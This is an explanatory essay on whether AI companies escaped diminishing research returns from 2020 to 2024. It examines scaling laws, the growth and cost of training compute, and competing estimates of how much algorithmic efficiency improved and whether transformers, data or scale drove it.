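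The actual gain is probably smaller. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. The 637 scientists surveyed also estimated their own savings, and they came from online panels that may have attracted frequent AI users.

AI has also sped up some stages of research much more than others. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Hypotheses don't add to knowledge until someone tests them. This problem is much less severe in mathematics, where researchers can check a proof against formal rules, than in biology, where they may have to make a protein and test it in a living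 system.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Help with reading could reduce the burden of knowledge, and the scientists in the Google survey reported more insights from other fields. But they also reported a shift towards safer questions, which could produce more papers without more breakthroughs.

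## What did AI companies buy with compute from 2020 to 2024?

AI companies released much better models every year or two between 2020 and 2024, while their spending on computing power rose sharply. Progress may have been this fast because an AI company could pay for a bigger training run and be fairly sure of getting a better model. A drug company, by contrast, pays researchers to look for ideas that they may not find.

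Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of this explanation in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tinkered and hoped for interesting results, and the years from roughly 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling". Companies had learned that if they combined compute, data and a large neural network in the right way, making everything bigger would give better results. He said companies loved this because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas funding research is much harder because you can only tell the researchers to go and come up with something.

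Sutskever contrasted two ways for an AI company to spend its money, but he didn't compare AI with other industries. Clancy does in his newsletter, What's New Under the Sun, using a 2020 master's thesis by Besiroglu to compare machine learning with the cases that Bloom and colleagues studied. The writer Gwern Branwen, in comments on the economics site Econlib in November 2024, compared AI to computing in general, where Moore's law continued despite diminishing returns. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on scaling, also brings up Moore's law in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He thinks that progress from compute may come from a succession of techniques that each eventually stop producing gains. Branwen and Ord both treat AI as similar to chips, so neither supports the idea that AI is an exception.

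### What would make AI an exception?

The claim that AI escaped diminishing returns could mean that progress didn't slow down, that output per researcher didn't fall, or that output per dollar didn't fall. The first two can be true even if the third is false. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, spends $10 million a year on compute, and improves its models by 10 points a year on some test. Three years later it has 150 researchers, spends $140 million a year on compute, and improves its models by 15 points a year. Progress has sped up, and output per researcher is the same as before, but improvement per million dollars of compute has fallen from one point to about a tenth of a point.

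Steady progress alone wouldn't make AI unusual, since chips also improved steadily while output per researcher collapsed.

Constant output per researcher would be unusual, but whether output stayed constant depends on what counts as a researcher. Bloom and colleagues include spending on equipment in their measure of research effort. If AI companies had bought chips instead of hiring people, their headcount would have stayed low, but their research effort would still have risen by this measure. Buying compute, like hiring, would then be one way for an industry to respond to diminishing returns.

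That leaves output per dollar, and here the best evidence comes from the formulas that persuaded companies to spend the money.

### How scaling laws work

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers call the measure of its error the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln(p), and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. The loss would be zero if the model always gave the right token a probability of 100%, and it is about 3 if the model typically gives the right token a probability of 5%.

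A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as a model gets bigger or its developers train it on more data or with more compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed three simple formulas:

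$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is the training compute, assuming developers use it as efficiently as possible. Each formula applies when only that factor limits the model's performance. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c depend on details such as the model's vocabulary and have no deeper meaning.

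The formula for compute held over eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of the trend flattening at the top. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss, even when Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40.

This is why Sutskever could call the investment low-risk. A company could train a series of small, cheap models, plot their losses, and extend the line to estimate the loss of a larger model before building it. A drug company has no comparable method, since a drug's success in mice is a poor predictor of its success in people.

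### Bigger models or more data?

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. They recommended that a company with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice, and over the next two years they trained many large models on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size.

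The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that includes size and data together. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the idea production function, it reads:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{a}{N^{p}} + \frac{b}{D^{q}}$$

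E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model means less data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go to a model about 3.2 times as big, trained on about 3.2 times as much data.

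According to Hoffmann, Kaplan and colleagues' main mistake was using the same training schedule for every model. This made shorter training runs look worse than necessary, and so made data look less useful.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as much data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. A later replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), questions the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, so the formula's exact exponents are less certain than they first seemed.

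Some of the progress came from research rather than from buying more compute. Chinchilla improved on Gopher without any extra compute because researchers had found a better recipe, and its smaller size made it cheaper to run. In his comments, Branwen credits this change with much of the later fall in prices for users, and he guesses that models would often have been about ten times more expensive without it. The research also showed that companies following Kaplan's version of the low-risk investment had been wasting a good part of their money.

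### A million times more compute

In the formula for compute, the exponent of 0.05 is very small. If a company doubles its compute, the loss is multiplied by 2 to the power −0.05, or 0.966, so it falls by just 3.4%. To halve the loss, the company needs to multiply its compute by some factor k such that:

$$k^{-0.05} = \frac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$$

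| Increase in compute | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.4% |
| 10-fold | 11% |
| 67-fold | 19% |
| 1,000-fold | 29% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 50% |

Ord builds his argument on this calculation in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). The well-known graphs of scaling laws show a straight downward line on logarithmic axes. Along that line, compute rises by many orders of magnitude while the loss falls by about half an order of magnitude. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem manageable if the resources it requires grow even as the fourth or fifth power.

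The same was true of the models companies released. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each was clearly better than the last, but Ord points out that anyone would hope for that after putting in 70 times the resources. He thinks the rapid growth of data centres was an impressive feat of logistics, but that it should be counted as a cost.

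If technology is measured by accuracy in Ord's sense and effort by training compute, the returns to research (r) are 0.05, compared with about 5 for chips and 0.14 to 0.18 for corn seed. If compute grows about fourfold every year, the loss falls by a steady 7% a year. This is the familiar pattern in which progress looks smooth as long as inputs keep growing exponentially. Ord suspects that the growth in inputs may be hiding fundamental weaknesses in how the models learn.

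However, an r of 0.05 isn't directly comparable with the figures for chips and corn. It applies only if methods stay the same, whereas researchers in the other industries were improving their methods throughout. Ord does consider better methods, but says they have only reduced the compute needed for a given loss, by a factor of about three each year. They haven't changed the exponent, so halving the loss from its current level would still take a million times more compute.

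The number also depends heavily on how you measure error. In Kaplan's formula, more compute can remove all of the loss, but in Hoffmann's formula it can't remove one part, E. Suppose the exponents p and q are both 0.3. Since model size and data each grow with the square root of compute, the avoidable part of the loss is then proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Halving that part would take about 100 times more compute, rather than a million times more. Companies increased compute by almost that much in three years.

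In Hoffmann's results, the loss falls more and more slowly than a straight line on the graph would imply, and Ord thinks this makes scaling look worse. But the curve would bend even if the avoidable part of the loss followed a perfect power law, because the unavoidable part makes up a growing share of the remaining loss.

The loss is also a logarithm, so halving it is a bigger improvement than it sounds. If the loss falls from 3 to 1.5, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 5% to 22%. The choice of unit is a problem here, as it is with Guzey and colleagues' wheat field, because nobody buys a language model for its loss and there is no strong reason to prefer one unit over another.

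Tests of practical skills are easier to interpret, and they also show diminishing returns. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked at how often AI-written programs worked. Raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. By extrapolation, a $1 billion model would reach about 80% and a $1 trillion model 90%. Each added percentage point cost about $9 million between $10 million and $100 million, and would cost about $180 million between $100 million and $1 billion.

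CSET's extrapolation assumes that companies change only their budgets. Actual pass rates were already above 90% when CSET published the figures, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. So the figures are a poor forecast of what AI can do, but good evidence that each extra dollar spent on compute alone was bringing less and less improvement.

### Did companies know what they were buying?

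Branwen's comments on Econlib were a response to the economist Scott Sumner, who had argued that training on more text must have severe diminishing returns. Sumner wrote that somebody who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks wouldn't know even twice as much after reading a hundred more.

Branwen agreed, but said that everyone in the field already knew this. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start", he wrote, and companies were using the power laws to forecast and design their models. They knew roughly how much improvement each increase in compute would bring, and they paid for it anyway. In a short note, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, he writes that people who talk of "diminishing returns" really mean that a model has done worse than the known scaling laws would predict.

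TIME described reports by Reuters and Bloomberg in November 2024 that leading companies were getting diminishing returns from scaling, and an earlier report that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had fallen short of expectations. Branwen listed several possible reasons for the shortfall. The training run might have failed for technical reasons, or the model might have used only ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which should have produced only a modest improvement. More worryingly, the model might have predicted text as well as it should have without becoming any more useful. Companies would have been getting less than they had paid for only if the model had failed to follow the scaling law, or if better text prediction no longer brought more useful skills.

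Branwen wrote his comments two months before Ord's essay came out, though people often treat them as an answer to it. They do answer the suggestion that companies had misread their own graphs. They don't dispute Ord's arithmetic, because returns can diminish steeply even when companies know that they do. Ord gives a similar account of why people like Sutskever were so impressed by the scaling laws. They saw that a large company could afford training runs thousands of times bigger than any before, and that this might eventually lead to a system that could do more than half of all human work. Even a very inefficient route to such a system could be worth taking.

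Output per dollar fell on the measures that researchers use, but it may not have fallen when measured in revenue. A small improvement can be worth a great deal if it makes a model reliable enough to sell to a new group of customers. OpenAI has published graphs in which its compute and its revenue both tripled every year, and presented more compute as the cause of more revenue. Ord doubts this, because revenue would have to rise in exact proportion to compute, even though the loss hardly responds to compute and revenue also depends on competitors, prices and the number of potential customers left. He thinks it more likely that higher revenue lets the company buy more compute. He is probably right that two matching graphs can't be used to establish the cause, and the companies haven't published stronger evidence.

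### Where the extra compute came from

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. It finds a similar rate for the largest models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a somewhat higher rate at Meta. The trend was regular enough to be useful for forecasting. Extrapolating from GPT-3 in 2020 at four- to fivefold a year gives between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

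A company can increase its training compute by using faster chips, more chips, or longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 chip speed has grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold, and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. More chips and longer runs cost more money. Faster chips may too, and a chip that is twice as fast could be twice as expensive.

To separate the effect of higher spending from that of cheaper computing, we need prices. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the final training run for 41 models that were each among the ten largest when they came out. The researchers counted only energy and the value that the chips lost during the run, since chips are still usable afterward. This cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. When they used the price of renting the same chips from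 a cloud provider instead, the costs were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate. They also estimated that the amount of computing a dollar buys grew by a factor of 1.38 a year (0.14 orders of magnitude).

The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that compute for the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The shares are calculated from logarithms so that they add up to 100% even though the factors multiply.

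| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Higher spending | 2.4 | 61% |
| Cheaper chips | 1.38 | 22% |
| Remainder | 1.27 | 17% |
| Total | 4.2 | 100% |

Much of the remainder probably comes from chips too. Cottier and colleagues measured chips by their speed at fairly precise arithmetic, but AI developers have switched to much faster, less precise number formats, and the 1.38 figure leaves out this one-off gain. The figures also come from slightly different sets of models. Higher spending seems to have provided about three fifths of the growth in compute, and cheaper computing most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

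*On AI and Compute*, an essay about an OpenAI analysis, cited Ryan Carey's observation that the compute used in the largest projects was doubling every 3.5 months, while compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly. The essay concluded that even companies as big as Google and Amazon couldn't sustain that growth for more than about two and a half years. Doubling every 3.5 months is nearly elevenfold growth a year, and growth among the largest models did slow to about fourfold a year after 2018. Companies then sustained the slower rate for at least another six years, which the essay gave no reason to expect.

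Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Before 2018, AI experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. After that, they needed large, purpose-built clusters of chips, which take time and money to build.

### Who did the research behind cheaper chips?

AI companies could benefit from falling chip prices without doing any research themselves, because the chip industry did it. By Bloom and colleagues' count, that industry's research effort had grown 18-fold. AI companies paid for some of this work through the price of their chips, but counts of AI researchers don't include it.

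By a rough estimate, AI companies would have had to spend about twice as much for the same compute if the chip industry's research effort had not grown. With a research workforce still at its 1971 size, growth in transistor density would have slowed to about 9% a year. If compute per dollar had also grown at 9% a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, it would have risen by less than a third, when in fact it rose about two and a half times. This is only an illustration, because density and price are different things.

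A count of the researchers who made compute cheaper for AI should also include those at Nvidia, which grew enormously over this period. Guzey and colleagues objected to counting Nvidia towards Moore's law because it doesn't manufacture chips, but much of the gain in compute for AI comes from chips designed for the arithmetic that neural networks use.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and GPT-4 less than three years later. The table gives Cottier and colleagues' estimates of the full cost of developing each model, including experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run.

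| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 67-fold |
| Hardware cost of development | $4 million | $90 million | 23-fold |
| Listed contributors | 25 | 284 | 11-fold |
| MMLU score | 44% | 86% | – |

Each dollar of hardware spending bought about three times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. The 23-fold rise in spending accounts for about three quarters of the increase in compute on a logarithmic scale, an even larger share than in the general trend. OpenAI's partners also had to spend far more than the $90 million up front. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips and other hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy.

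The test scores help explain why the companies were satisfied with what they bought. GPT-3 scored not far above the 25% that guessing would give on MMLU, while GPT-4 got most of the exam right, with an error rate a quarter of GPT-3's. By Kaplan's formula, 67 times more compute should reduce the loss by only about 19%, so a small fall in the loss can accompany a very large gain in useful ability.

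Compute doesn't account for the whole improvement, though. Chinchilla scored over 7 points more than Gopher with no more compute, and OpenAI's researchers also had three years to find better data and methods. Epoch AI attributes about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to scale.

OpenAI increased its spending on research staff along with its spending on compute. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost of four leading models. That share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so if hardware costs rose 23-fold, staff costs must have risen roughly 20-fold.

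These staff figures are much less certain than the ones for compute. Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much time each person spent on the project, and assumed 20% was typical. OpenAI may also have listed its contributors more generously in 2023 than in 2020. And one company's flagship project will grow faster than the field around it, just as Intel grew faster than the chip industry. But by Bloom and colleagues' measure, the research effort behind OpenAI's best model rose something like 20-fold in under three years, or less if wages rose, while chip research took 43 years to grow 18-fold.

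## How much of AI's efficiency gain came from new ideas?

Chinchilla showed that bigger training runs can't explain all of the progress in language models. Researchers usually call the rest "algorithmic progress" and measure it as growth in algorithmic efficiency. Like total factor productivity in an economy, it is whatever remains after counting the obvious inputs. It is an imperfect measure of researchers' output because it can grow without new ideas.

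### Two ways to measure efficiency

The simplest method for measuring efficiency gains is to pick a level of capability and find, at each date, the model that reaches it with the least compute. If the least compute needed was 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 10²³ FLOP the next, efficiency rose tenfold. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. The median gain across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold.

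These results can vary widely because only a few models fall near any one level of performance. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise about 240 million-fold in a year, as Anson Ho notes in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. The results also depend on which level is chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, but about every three weeks at 88%.

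The method also overstates efficiency gains when developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Distilled models are better evidence of how quickly others can catch up with the best models than of how quickly the best models improve.

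The second method is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this using the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. They started from Hoffmann's scaling law and assumed that better methods make each parameter and token count for more, by a constant percentage every year. By their best estimate, developers needed half as much compute to reach the same loss after 8.4 months, which is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The halving time could plausibly be as short as 4.5 months or as long as 14.3 (the 95% interval).

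Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss with a single capability score that combines results from 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, a running score of how able models are. They assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation shares a recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was

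$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated gain. The gain is fourfold a year with k from Llama 2 alone, and twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1. The three values of k come from only twelve models in total.

The table adds an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that Anson Ho lists in his essay, along with Ho's own judgement.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
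|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | statistical model | 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3; with later data, 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | statistical model | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | least compute | 16-fold (median), 20-fold (overall judgement) | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho (2026) | judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

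The ranges for Scher and for Anson Ho's judgement are 80% intervals, and the others are 95% intervals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives the older figure of two- to sixfold. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain for matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year.

### A possible bias in the statistics

The 2024 model assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can distort the result. If developers with better methods use less data because they need less, the model will underestimate the benefit of data and attribute too much of the improvement to methods. If they use more data, the model will attribute too little to methods. In a simulation where efficiency actually grew 45%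 a year, the estimate was 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

Some evidence supports the first case. Experiments that keep methods fixed put the exponent on data at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fitted value is about 0.04. Taken at face value, this difference would mean that their growth rate is nine times too high, and that the compute needed for a given loss halves every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. The exponents could differ for other reasons, such as the size of the models in the sample.

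Anson Ho thinks a gain of several-fold a year is still likely, because quite different approaches all point to it. But he finds it hard to see where such a gain came from. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between them, yet their designs are fairly similar.

### Removing one innovation at a time

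The trend in the 2024 paper implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues warned that they hadn't observed a gain of that size in their data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used experiments to see which innovations could together account for that gain.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small, modern transformer. Transformers, which date from 2017, are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The researchers replaced modern components, such as the way the network encodes word order or the rule for adjusting its parameters during training, with older ones, one at a time. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. For most components, it needed less than twice as much.

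The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from the LSTM to its successor, the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement. When Gundlach and colleagues measured all the changes together, the improvement was only 7.9-fold.

Estimates for other innovations came from the literature. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, improved efficiency about twofold. Better datasets improved it up to threefold, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6-fold. Including these, the total gain was about 76-fold, which left a gap of about 290-fold.

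### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some innovations help large models much more than small ones, so they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.) Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

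The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, a change in method whose benefit grows with the amount of training compute. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can avoid, Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM's loss fell with compute to the power −0.067. For a transformer with the older components, the power was −0.089. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C raised to the power 0.089/0.067, so

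$$\text{transformer's advantage} \propto \frac{C^{0.089/0.067}}{C} \approx C^{0.33}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the advantage. The modern components hardly changed the slope, which was −0.093 with all of them in place.

The other scale-dependent improvement was Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and data. The two approaches work about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at the compute typical of notable models in 2023, the correction improved efficiency 3.7-fold. The table shows how Gundlach and colleagues account for the gain up to that point, with shares calculated from logarithms.

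| Innovation | Gain in efficiency | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other innovations included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

A gap of 6.5-fold remains between this total and 22,000. Better data or innovations that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test might fill it.

Ho and colleagues described a very different history in their 2024 paper. They estimated that the transformer improved efficiency only about sevenfold, or a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which left most of the gain to a steady stream of other ideas. But their method assumed that the transformer reduced loss by a fixed percentage, and it attributed further improvement over time to general progress. If the transformer's advantage kept growing as companies bought more compute, the method would have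 counted much of that growth as general progress.

### Five orders of magnitude

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the 352-fold figure is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Anson Ho describes this as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The slopes might change in between, and over that distance a small error in them greatly changes the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

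The paper's headline figure has also changed between versions. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure, so a close match with 22,000 would have been partly luck.

The test may also have been unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers but have published very little on scaling up LSTMs, so Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. The 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing is also partly hypothetical, because nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022.

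The finding that most of the gain depended on scale is more secure than the exact numbers. The two scale-dependent improvements made up close to 90% of the gain in both versions, and they remained the majority in the tests with different slopes. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers benefit more from scale than LSTMs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the share may be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Two other papers estimate gains from mixture-of-experts of sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both find that the gain grows with compute.

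### Did better data do most of the work?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most of the apparent progress in algorithms. The core training methods, he says, barely changed between 2022 and 2024, while the data improved enormously. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that is far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite a nearly identical design. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and general knowledge, much of it similar to benchmark questions.

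Millidge compares the two models to a child who has never been to school and one whose parents have drilled them for the exam since birth. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as he could tell.

He admitted that he had little detailed evidence, and suggested training old and new designs on old and new data to see whether design or data mattered more. Patel and Han (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, compared with 3.7-fold for switching from the 2019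 recipe to the 2025 one.

If these gains were independent, the two changes together would improve efficiency about 44-fold. But Patel and Han's combined estimate is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains therefore seem to overlap, as they did in Gundlach's experiments.

The advantage of better data may also shrink as models grow. A small model can't learn much, so developers have to choose its training text carefully, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small training runs but stopped helping with enough compute. Patel and Han add that better recipes often mattered because they made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping the numbers inside the network from growing out of control, and small experiments can't show that benefit.

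These results don't contradict Gundlach's, because Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed body of text, which can't show whether other training data would have made the model better at mathematics. One of the paper's co-authors makes this point in a LessWrong discussion, *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, and says the paper's results don't settle how much data contributed to capabilities. The 22,000-fold figure also comes from loss, so better data may explain little of it. Data probably matters more for the estimates that use benchmarks, including the higher ones by Scher and by Ho, Denain and colleagues.

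Models kept improving in 2025, although Anson Ho says training compute hardly grew that year. Better data could also explain this, whereas an improvement that depends on scale brings no further gains if the scale stays the same.

Some of the progress in data came from new ideas, such as training a classifier to predict which web pages will improve a model. But companies also bought some of that progress. If a company pays doctors and mathematicians to write thousands of worked answers, its measured algorithmic efficiency rises, even if its researchers have discovered nothing.

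### Checking the estimates against GPT-2

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that the usual estimates describe a steady stream of better algorithms. He stresses that he has no experience training language models, but guesses that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning method have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

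Byrnes also criticises a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year in 2025. Over seven years, that rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds absurd. The criticism is slightly unfair, since Amodei was describing the rate in 2025 and thought it had been slower before.

His point about double-counting is stronger. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then find a clever way to get back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider would see only more chips, used as well as before. Multiplying the engineers' gain by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice.

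As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests a breakdown that would fit:

| Source | Possible reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better data | 8-fold |
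| Better learning methods | 5-fold |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5-fold |

Only the total gain has been measured. The breakdown shows that cost could have fallen dramatically with modest progress in learning methods, but other breakdowns would fit that total just as well.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides firmer numbers. Programmers try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using the same data and the same eight chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) combined the speedrun records with Karpathy's earlier replications and found an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. Adding a rough estimate for better data raises this to about 2.2-fold.

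Gundlach thinks much of the apparent gain from data came from using it better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, while later replications used more fresh text. He suspects that better data quality alone, for a dataset of the same size, produced a two- to fourfold gain.

Some contestants' tricks work only for small models, so the speedrun may overstate progress. But it also leaves out benefits that appear only at large scale and methods that companies keep secret. None of these small experiments cover training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. One estimate puts the benefit of the first such models at about tenfold on some tests, although they cost much more to run.

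### What researchers found and what companies bought

Byrnes gives an example of how using more compute can look like progress in algorithms. Suppose that everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and nobody improves the method again. As training runs grow, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM becomes ten times larger by 2025. The usual statistics would show a further tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2018 and 2025, or about 39% a year.

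Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency growth can depend entirely on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the design. Its efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second shows that the researchers have stopped improving the design.

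Something like this seems to have happened between 2017 and 2023. By Gundlach's estimates, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold to at least 352-fold, simply because training runs got bigger. The companies with the biggest runs probably gained the most. GPT-4, for example, used more than a thousand times as much compute as the typical notable model behind the 352-fold figure.

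Forethought calculates how much efficiency would have improved if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper, it estimates a 155-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, compared with 21,400-fold when compute grows as it actually did. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so later ideas raised efficiency even more slowly.

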